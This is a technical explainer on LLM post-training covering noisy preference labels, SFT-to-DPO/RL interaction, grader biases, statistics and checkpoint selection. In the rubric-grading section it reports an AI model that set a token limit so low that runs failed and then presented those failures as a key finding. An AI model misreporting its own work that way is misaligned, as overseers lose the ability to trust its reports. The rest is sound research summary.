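PLC-DPO and RW-DPO judge each pair separately. Both assume that a label is suspect if the partly trained model strongly disagrees with it. PLC-DPO compares each pair's margin with the recent average and mixes three losses, which treat the label as correct, reversed or a tie. RW-DPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded vote as

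w × P(chosen preferred) + (1 − w) × P(rejected preferred)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence on training, and 0 reverses its preference label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking of the pair clearly contradicts the label.

Both methods kept steady win rates as the share of flipped labels rose, even though they were poor at finding the flips. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of them, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. PLC-DPO's corrections were no more likely than random ones to fall on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, although their accuracy on clean preference pairs fell slightly. They may have found errors already in UltraFeedback, or helped mainly by restraining DPO.

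Having only one vote per pair also limits what any such method can do. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true difference in reward is 2 and flipped labels are as common as correct ones, even a method that knows the true rewards will misjudge at least 12 per cent of the labels. When the two rewards are nearly equal, it can do little better than guess.

Gains from robust losses don't always carry over to new settings. Dr. DPO is a method that guards against the worst plausible noise. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, it won 82.9 per cent of comparisons on summaries with 40 per cent of labels flipped, while DPO won 56.1 per cent. But when Cho and colleagues trained on unaltered UltraFeedback data, Dr. DPO beat DPO in 10 of 21 comparisons. PLC-DPO did well on average in those tests, but with the smallest model it won 42.5 per cent of comparisons on MT-Bench.

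Collecting more votes per pair, as in Nvidia's dataset, addresses the errors directly but costs several times as much. Removing disputed pairs and then training on the majority label does not solve the problem of certainty, because the remaining labels are nearly unanimous and the KL penalty has the least effect on those. A developer with several votes per pair could instead train towards the share of judges who preferred each answer, which keeps the target finite whenever the votes are divided.

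Training for fewer epochs limits memorisation, but the best number varies. One epoch was too many for some of the summarisation models, whereas Zephyr performed best after three. The per-pair corrections, however, need some extra training because they depend on the model's own margins. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, 17 to 42 per cent of RW-DPO's flags were correct after one epoch, and 24 to 50 per cent after two.

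The most direct way to address poor coverage is to collect new on-policy pairs. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, the developer trains with DPO, has the new model write more answers, collects preferences on them and repeats the process with the new model as the reference. If training has made a bad answer common, that answer will soon appear in a pair and be rejected. However, because the reference is reset each round, the penalty limits only how far the model moves within a round, and the model can drift a long way over several.

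Experiments support using fresh data, but not conclusively. Wang and colleagues trained their final models by reinforcement learning on fresh answers because their earlier work had found this substantially better than DPO with similar data. That comparison also changed the training algorithm, so the improvement may not be due to fresh data alone. In the mathematics experiment with the Baichuan models, where the algorithm stayed the same, on-policy pairs clearly helped the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one. Fresh answers also don't remove bias from the labels. If the judge favours long answers, training on each new round of pairs will make the model's answers longer.

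## Does a better first stage give a better second stage?

A better SFT model often gives a better model after the second stage, but the SFT model with the highest benchmark score may not be the best one to continue from. The second stage also needs a model that can still produce varied answers, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

The second stage starts from the SFT model's weights, so it inherits that model's skills and gaps. In DPO, the SFT model is usually also the reference model, so the final model's probabilities depend on the SFT model's. If ideal training multiplies the odds of a preferred answer against its rival by 10, an answer that started with a 50 per cent chance rises to 91 per cent, but one that started at 5 per cent rises only to 34 per cent.

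Developers often have the SFT model write the candidate answers for the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers throughout. If SFT has left the model giving nearly the same answer every time, the second stage has few differences between answers to learn from.

### Higher scores after SFT, lower scores after reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to test how well SFT results predict the final result. Their second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, not DPO.

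The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct on worked solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning for three epochs. They repeated the reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT recipe and kept the best result. The score was the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Eight epochs of SFT on the same examples gave a better score after SFT than two epochs, but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly but led to a lower final score than training on randomly chosen ones. In some runs with a small Qwen3 base model, SFT greatly improved the score, yet the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than it would have without SFT. A little repetition did help in most experiments, where two epochs on half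 the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting the final score from the SFT model. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, followed by R², the share of the variation in final scores that the prediction explains:

| Measured after SFT | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B |
|---|---|---|
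| Average accuracy | 0.75; 0.57 | 0.78; 0.29 |
| Validation loss | 0.94; 0.88 | 0.90; 0.79 |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95; 0.87 | 0.92; 0.57 |

Validation loss predicted the second-stage result better than the benchmark score did here, although it is often a poor guide to the quality of the SFT model's own answers when training lasts several epochs. Both findings can hold because the overconfidence that raises the loss may not harm the model's most likely answer, but it does make the alternative answers that reinforcement learning depends on rarer.

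The loss is a good predictor only when all the models were trained on the same kind of data. Kang and colleagues left the loss out when they compared different SFT datasets, because it also depends on how closely a model's training data resembles the validation examples. Success within 64 attempts was still a good predictor, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for average accuracy.

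These results come from 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models in the main comparison, all tested on mathematics. The researchers left Qwen3 out of the correlations because its final scores differed little between SFT versions. Average accuracy was still useful, with a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.75.

### Why success within many attempts matters

The reinforcement-learning algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

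Suppose one SFT model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 25 per cent chance on every problem. Their average accuracy is the same. The first model can't improve, because its 16 answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. The second produces a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 99 per cent of problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the second model solves practically all of them, while the first solves only a quarter.

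To estimate success within k attempts, Kang and colleagues had each model try every problem n times and counted the c correct answers:

success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. They used n = 256 and k = 64. A problem that the model solves in only 4 of 256 attempts adds little to average accuracy, because the success rate is 1.6 per cent, but the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 69 per cent. This measure takes far more computation than the validation loss, especially when the answers are long.

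### Few direct tests with DPO

Few studies have tested how the length of SFT, or overfitting during it, affects the result of DPO. Kang and colleagues leave that question to later work. In the large study of DPO settings, Mahadik kept the SFT settings fixed and left tuning the two stages together to later work.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) tested this question directly by training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find security flaws in code. An attempt counted as correct only if the model found the flaw in the faulty code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it. DPO scored 34.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, when it started from a model with five epochs of SFT instead of one. With GRPO, however, starting from five epochs gave a score 9.1 per cent lower than starting from three, and success within eight attempts fell sharply.

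The same extra SFT helped DPO but hurt reinforcement learning, probably because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't need the model to keep finding new answers. But the SFT model also wrote the answers in those pairs, so better pairs may explain some of the improvement. The original model succeeded in only 7.5 per cent of attempts at this task, so extra SFT probably had more room to help than it would in ordinary chat.

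By contrast, *Zephyr* (2023) reports that its chat model did best with one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. When SFT had lasted longer, longer DPO training made the model worse. This result may differ partly because other models wrote Zephyr's preference pairs.

A third test found that more SFT had almost no effect on the result of DPO. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy after DPO was 89.5 per cent with no SFT, 89.8 per cent with three epochs and 90.1 per cent with nine. In a task with only two possible answers, a preference pair contains the same information as an SFT example, so DPO can teach the task by itself. The same isn't true of open-ended answers, for which *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*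 (2026) found that DPO without SFT often did no better than SFT alone.

The learning rate in SFT may matter as well as the length of training. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), a lower learning rate during SFT led to better models after DPO. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, SFT on both chosen and rejected answers improved the later DPO model, which suggests that the choice of training data also matters.

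Differences between DPO settings make all these comparisons harder to interpret. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mahadik's best DPO run would beat the SFT model in about 73 per cent of comparisons, but the worst runs did worse than the SFT model. Researchers who try several SFT checkpoints with one DPO setting may therefore mistake an unsuitable setting for a bad checkpoint. No one seems to have published a test of whether the SFT validation loss predicts quality after DPO.

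### Learning from two weak answers

In the Olmo 3 experiment, SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse, while preference training on pairs containing the same answers improved it. This pattern can occur even when both answers in a pair are worse than the model's own.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The chosen answers came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a version with 1.7 billion. Both were worse at the task than the models in training. The table gives the average score on seven sets of questions, based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

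| Training | Qwen3 8B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 48.5 | 43.8 |
| Preference training on the pairs | 52.9 | 51.3 |

Sun and colleagues used ORPO as the preference method because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 per cent. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a preference term, so the ORPO models were imitating the same weak answers as the SFT models. The comparison with the rejected answers more than made up for the harm from imitating them.

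Geng, Ivison and colleagues had already found this pattern with DPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5.

The gain was larger for the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. DPO on pairs from two small Qwen models (3 and 1.5 billion parameters) raised the model's average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO with the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

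The difference between two weak answers can point towards better ones. Suppose the model in training includes units in 90 per cent of its answers to physics questions. The chosen answers come from a weaker model that includes them 70 per cent of the time, and the rejected answers come from a still weaker model that includes them 40 per cent of the time. SFT that fits the chosen answers perfectly would lower the rate of the model in training to 70 per cent.

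In 42 per cent of the pairs, only the chosen answer has units, and in 12 per cent, only the rejected answer does. So when just one answer has units, it is chosen 3.5 times as often as it is rejected. If nothing else about the answers matters and β is 1, ideal DPO multiplies the model's odds of giving units by 3.5, which raises its rate from 90 to 97 per cent.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea by counting bold headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it from 5.9.

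The heading experiment also shows the danger of learning from differences. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but the pairs didn't indicate how many were enough.

Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple classifier, that a student can improve by training to prefer one teacher's labels over a worse teacher's, even if the student is already better than both. This works only if the teachers' mistakes don't reinforce the student's own and training stops before the student picks up too many of the teachers' mistakes.

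Preference pairs can make a model worse even when the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Tülu 3 got worse when trained on pairs whose chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and whose rejected answers came from 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both answers became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because both were much better than Tülu 3's own answers. Sun and colleagues found that pairs from two search agents in the ZeroSearch family lowered Qwen3 8B's score on one set of questions by 1.3 points.

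### Which stage sets a model's values?

The stances a model takes on contested topics often come from SFT, even when developers chose the data only to teach instruction-following. Bhatia and colleagues estimated that 72 per cent of the relevant answers in the WildChat data were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, supported the position in question. Training on WildChat made a small Llama 3 model more neutral on immigration, whereas training on Alpaca raised the model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed its probability of a neutral one.

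Ordinary preference data then had little effect on these stances. To build pairs with a clear difference in stance, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answers labelled as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. With the labels reversed, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which had been rare after SFT, as the odds calculation predicts for an answer that starts with a low probability.

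The training method mattered too. On the same supportive pairs, SimPO raised the probability of support by only 0.15, and PPO did not change it. Weakening PPO's KL penalty allowed larger changes. Later training can therefore change the values a model learned during SFT, but it may need strongly contrasting data and enough freedom to move away from the SFT model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post, they applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety tests, these models scored much like the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

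## How well do human and model graders measure quality, and how should a checkpoint be chosen?

Human and model graders can usually tell a much better model from a much worse one, but both have biases. The differences between checkpoints from the same run are often too small to detect with a few hundred gradings. A sound way to choose a checkpoint is to grade each one's answers to held-out prompts, then confirm the choice on different held-out prompts.

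### How the graders work and what they miss

In a human comparison, a person reads a prompt and two answers, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. This is the most direct test if the aim is to please people. It is also slow and expensive, and the results are noisy because even trained contractors often disagree. People who don't know a subject can also miss a mistake that is stated confidently.

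A model judge does the same job for much less money. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard-Auto automatically grades answers to the 500 Arena Hard prompts. The judge first writes its own answer. It then compares, in writing, the answers from the model under test and a fixed opponent, and rates the difference on a five-point scale. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, and a program turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. When Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of this system, the choice of opponent and the wording of the judge's instructions affected the results most.

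A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. But *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that reward models were consistently, though only slightly, worse than other model judges at predicting which code developers preferred. A reward model is also a poor judge of a checkpoint that was trained to raise its score, since the checkpoint may have over-optimised that score.

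In checkable tests, a program grades the answers, as in RLVR. The grading is not biased towards long or polite answers, and the same answer gets the same grade every time. But these tests cover only what a program can check. A mathematics test that compares final results will accept a correct number reached by a wrong argument, and it may reject a correct number in an unexpected format.

Graders can assess more complex work with a rubric, which lists everything a good result must contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models on tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average, but the group would have rejected or revised every task if an employee had submitted it. The easier items may account for much of the score. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6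 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone grading only the clarity of the write-up could easily have missed this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models on the group's tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

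### Order effects

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, presented each pair of answers in both orders. When judging overall quality, the judges chose the same answer both times in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. In 16.4 per cent they chose whichever answer came first, and in 5.4 per cent whichever came second. The judges favoured the first answer on average in every language and on every criterion.

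In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), by contrast, all three model judges favoured the second answer when comparing pairs of chatbot answers in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60 per cent of the time, while people picked it almost exactly half the time. Because the bias differs between judges, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

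Randomising the order removes the bias from the average but leaves the noise it adds to the verdicts. Judging every pair in both orders is better, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when both verdicts agree. Suppose checkpoint A wins in both orders on 45 per cent of prompts, checkpoint B wins in both on 35 per cent, and the verdict flips on the other 20 per cent. Counting each flip as a tie, worth half a win, gives A a win rate of 55 per cent. Reporting the flip rate is also useful, because a judge whose verdict flips on half the prompts is not much use for choosing between similar checkpoints.

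### Length effects

The model judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time when people rated two answers as equally good but the judge did not. The figure ranged from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers much more than people did, while two smaller judges favoured them slightly less.

A judge's preference for longer answers can decide a close contest. Suppose one checkpoint always writes the longer answer, and people see a tie on 40 per cent of prompts and prefer each checkpoint on 30 per cent. If a tie counts as half a win, people give each checkpoint a win rate of 50 per cent. A judge that agrees with people on the clear cases but picks the longer answer in 68.7 per cent of the ties gives the wordier checkpoint a win rate of 57.5 per cent. Using more prompts would reduce the random error in this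 figure but not the bias.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Feuer and colleagues cite, corrects for length by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer and the difference in length, then using it to estimate the win rate at equal length. A simpler check is to compute the win rate only on prompts where the two answers have similar lengths. Both methods can overcorrect when the extra words are useful, so they are best used to flag wins that depend on length.

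In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test of questions about code repositories, answer length explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. Judging answers about code probably leaves less room for taste than judging open-ended chat.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. The quality of the answers didn't explain this, nor did their order or explicit knowledge of which model had written them.

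Model judges do not always favour their own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the win rate each judge gave its own family with the win rate the other judges gave that family. The Gemma and Llama judges' figures were 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges', but the Qwen judge's was 2.8 points lower.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

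When two checkpoints come from the same run, much of a model judge's bias towards writing like its own should cancel, since both checkpoints' answers resemble the judge's writing to about the same degree. The bias can return if the judge or a closely related model wrote the training answers, because a checkpoint that imitates those answers more closely may score higher for resembling the judge's writing. The bias also matters when a checkpoint's answer is compared with a human-written reference.

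### How often do judges agree with people?

How often model graders agree with people varies widely by task. In *DeepRepoQA*, a panel of models agreed with a panel of people on 88.2 per cent of comparisons between systems. On general chatbot conversations, the three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* agreed with people only about 70 per cent of the time, but with each other about 80 per cent of the time. The judges therefore share some errors, which adding more judges to a panel would leave in place.

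A judge that agreed with people on older models may not agree with them on newer ones. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed strongly with people when its designers first tested it. On pairs of stories from newer models, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for people. Overall agreement was 64.9 per cent.

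The harm a judge's errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic, which an agreement rate alone doesn't show. If a judge disagrees with people at random on 30 per cent of pairs, a true win rate of 60 per cent appears as 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The better model still comes out ahead, but the developer needs about six times as many prompts to be equally sure of it. If the disagreements all favour longer answers, the worse model can win by writing more.

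A small sample of human grades can reveal such a bias and help correct it. *DIAL* (2026) does this with an elaborate statistical model that removes order effects from several judges and then combines them. The basic idea is to subtract the judge's average error. Suppose a judge gives a checkpoint a win rate of 58 per cent on 1,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, which people also grade, the judge's win rate is 6 points higher than theirs. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 52 per cent.

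The correction adds noise. If the judge agrees with people on 88 per cent of pairs, the corrected figure is uncertain by 5.6 points, compared with 7 points for the 200 human verdicts alone. If it agrees on 70 per cent, the uncertainty is about 8 points, so the developer would do better to use the human verdicts alone. More careful weighting avoids this loss of precision, but a weak judge still adds little information.

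### When style outweighs substance

A judge could match people's preferences perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a model is accurate or safe. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, presented at ICLR 2025, to test this. It combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into 152,380 items, all with known correct answers.

They first asked judges to rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. With four different judges, the average correlation between a model's style score and its overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because each judge gave both scores and a good overall impression could have raised the style score.

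Their next experiment is better evidence, because it changed one thing at a time. They took the answers of the top-scoring model, altered all of them in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

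The judge penalised a rude tone far more than a major factual error. The comparison is a little uneven, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact only one. The judge may also have missed the errors, in which case a more knowledgeable judge would penalise them more, but a developer using this judge gets the same scores either way.

The clearest warning for checkpoint selection comes from their tests before and after DPO. They started from three versions of Llama 3 8B with different SFT data and used UltraFeedback for the preference pairs:

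| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Each time, the judge's score rose and world knowledge fell. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance. After DPO, the Tülu version was better than the Magpie version on all three measures of substance, yet the judge gave it less than a third of the Magpie version's score.

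Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with these measures of substance, but some of the correlations they report are weak, not zero. Across eight leading models, the Arena Hard score had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, a figure of 0.40 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.9. The judges are also from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may catch more errors. Separate tests of facts and safety are worth running whatever the exact correlation, because one model in the table gained 22.8 points from the judge while losing knowledge.

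### How many gradings are enough?

If a checkpoint has a win rate p on n prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate near 50 per cent, this gives:

| Prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

A win rate of 54 per cent from 200 prompts is consistent with a model that is no better than its opponent, or slightly worse. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. Judging the same prompt in both orders doesn't double the sample, because both verdicts are about the same two answers.

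Comparing two checkpoints by their win rates against a third model requires an even larger sample. With 200 independent prompts for each, the difference between their win rates is uncertain by almost 10 points. Comparing the checkpoints directly, or at least on the same prompts, removes much of this noise.

Suppose one checkpoint gets 80 per cent of 1,000 questions right on a test with checkable answers, and another gets 82 per cent. If they answered separate sets of questions, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of ±3.4 points. If they answered the same questions and their results differed on only 100, with the second checkpoint right on 60 of those and the first on 40, the margin would shrink to ±2.0 points, because the 900 questions on which they had the same result would no longer add noise.

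All these margins cover only the random error from sampling prompts, not the judge's biases or any differences between the sampled prompts and those of real users.

### Does grading beat the loss, and does either beat the last checkpoint?

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested how much a developer gains by choosing a checkpoint carefully. Their main analysis covers 60 SFT runs on mathematics problems, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most runs made about three passes over roughly 2,700 examples, and a few made about nine. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, so each run had 10, 11 or 31 candidates.

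They compared three ways of choosing, each based on the same held-out problems, of which there were a little over 300 per dataset:

- **Lowest NLL:** take the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the reference solutions.
- **Generated accuracy:** have every checkpoint solve the problems and take the one with the most correct answers.
- **Checkpoint agreement:** find the most common answer to each problem among all the run's checkpoints, and take the checkpoint that gives these answers most often.

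The third method needs no answer key. If seven of ten checkpoints answer 12 to a problem, those seven each get a point, whether or not 12 is correct. The method works only to the extent that wrong answers are more scattered than correct ones.

Chang and colleagues then measured each choice on separate test questions, 1,319 from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 500 from the harder MATH-500. The table gives the average difference in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals:

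| Method | Against lowest NLL | Against the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest NLL | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

Choosing a checkpoint by grading the model's own answers worked better than choosing by loss. Keeping the last checkpoint would have worked about as well as grading, and better than choosing by loss.

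More validation data helped the two methods that use generated answers. Going from 32 problems to the full set raised test accuracy by 0.32 points when checkpoints were chosen by generated accuracy and by 0.29 points when they were chosen by agreement. The gain for NLL was 0.05 points, with an interval that included zero. These results fit the idea that grading is a noisy measure of quality, so a larger sample improves it, while the loss is a fairly precise measure of something other than quality.

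Most of these results came from a new analysis of existing runs, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues therefore fixed every step of the analysis in advance, then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions. With 1,024 validation questions, the two methods beat NLL by 1.05 and 1.08 points, and again had no clear advantage over the last checkpoint (+0.09 and +0.12). In a further test with 1,024 grade-school problems, generated accuracy benefited from the extra data, but its 0.45-point lead over NLL could have been chance.

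The interval in the main analysis includes zero, which doesn't prove that choosing a checkpoint is useless, but it does suggest that any average gain over the last checkpoint was below about 0.4 points. Choosing by generated accuracy did better than using the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 setups and worse in 10.

The last checkpoint may be unusually strong in these runs because the learning rate shrank steadily towards zero, which tends to help a model settle. The tests also covered only the kind of task the models had trained on. O'Neill and colleagues found that extra epochs can damage instruction following while performance on the trained task holds steady, so always keeping the last checkpoint is risky for a general assistant. None of the runs used DPO, where the win rate often peaks well before training ends.

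### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and a developer tests each on its own random set of 200 questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The highest of the ten will be about 84 per cent on average, so choosing that checkpoint will seem to gain 4 points even though all ten are equally accurate.

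Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller when they are scored on the same questions, but Chang and colleagues could still measure it. They split the test questions in half at random, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this 200 times for each of 75 runs. The chosen checkpoint led by an average of 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 on the other half, so almost all the apparent gain came from choosing and testing on the same questions.

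Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to inflate that score. The inflation grows with more candidates and shrinks with more prompts, and it affects human win rates and model judges' scores in the same way. A developer can compare 30 checkpoints on the same prompts, but has to measure the winner on new ones.

### Choosing an SFT checkpoint: an example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter assistant to answer questions for an online shop, first with four epochs of SFT and then one epoch of DPO. The numbers in this example are invented.

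Before training, the developer holds back 2,500 customer prompts: 500 for choosing checkpoints, 1,000 to confirm the SFT choice and 1,000 for the end of the DPO stage. All the prompts from one customer go into the same set, so a reworded question can't appear in both training and testing. The developer also sets aside 500 checkable instructions unrelated to the shop, and 1,000 factual questions.

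During the two runs, the developer logs these curves:

| Curve | What it can detect | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | a run that has become unstable or isn't learning | whether the learning carries over to new prompts |
| SFT validation loss | a badly set learning rate, growing overconfidence | whether the answers have got worse |
| DPO validation loss and reward accuracy | whether the model predicts preferences on new pairs | what the model itself writes |
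| Chosen and rejected rewards, separately | likelihood displacement | which answers gained the probability |
| KL divergence from the reference model | how far the model has moved | whether the move was an improvement |
| Length of generated answers | padding, endless repetition | whether extra length is useful |

The developer also writes down in advance how the checkpoint will be chosen. Any checkpoint that scores more than 5 points below the starting model's 75 per cent on the unrelated instructions is rejected. Of the rest, the developer chooses the one with the most acceptable answers to the 500 customer prompts. A model judge marks each answer as acceptable or not using a list of the shop's actual prices and policies, and the developer checks 100 of its verdicts by hand.

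| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Acceptable answers | Unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.84 | 68% | 75% |
| Epoch 2 | 0.79 | 73% | 74% |
| Epoch 3 | 0.86 | 79% | 73% |
| Epoch 4 | 0.97 | 79% | 64% |

Epoch 4 fails the instruction test, which leaves epochs 2 and 3. The developer tests both on the 1,000 fresh prompts. Epoch 3 alone gives an acceptable answer on 90 of them, and epoch 2 alone on 50. Epoch 3's rate of acceptable answers is therefore 4.0 percentage points higher, with a margin of ±2.3, so the developer rejects epoch 2 even though it has the lowest loss. Epoch 3 led by 6 points on the prompts used for choosing, and some shrinkage on fresh prompts is normal.

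If epoch 3 had led by only 1 point, the test would not have shown which checkpoint was better. Epoch 2 would then be a reasonable choice for its slightly better instruction following, but not for its loss. The developer could also run a short DPO trial from each checkpoint, since the better SFT model isn't always the better starting point.

### Choosing a DPO checkpoint

DPO starts from epoch 3, which is also the reference model and the opponent. The judge comes from a different model family than the one that labelled the preference pairs, so that it is less likely to share that model's tastes. It compares answers to the 500 prompts for choosing, in both orders:

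| Progress | Validation loss | Chosen reward | Average length | Win rate | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the epoch | 0.62 | +0.1 | 120 words | 56% | 81% |
| Half | 0.56 | −0.2 | 130 words | 61% | 81% |
| End | 0.50 | −1.5 | 210 words | 63% | 75% |

The last checkpoint has the lowest loss and the highest win rate, but its 2-point lead in win rate over the halfway checkpoint is well within the margin of error. Its answers are also 60 per cent longer, and its chosen reward has dropped sharply. Both changes are reasons to read its answers, though not to reject it.

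The developer therefore asks people to compare the two checkpoints on 400 of the fresh prompts, and they prefer the last one 42 per cent of the time. The margin of error is ±4.8 points, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 1,000 factual questions, the last checkpoint gets 90 wrong that the halfway one got right, and 30 right that the halfway one got wrong. That is a net loss of 6.0 points, with a margin of ±2.1. Either result would be enough to reject the last checkpoint.

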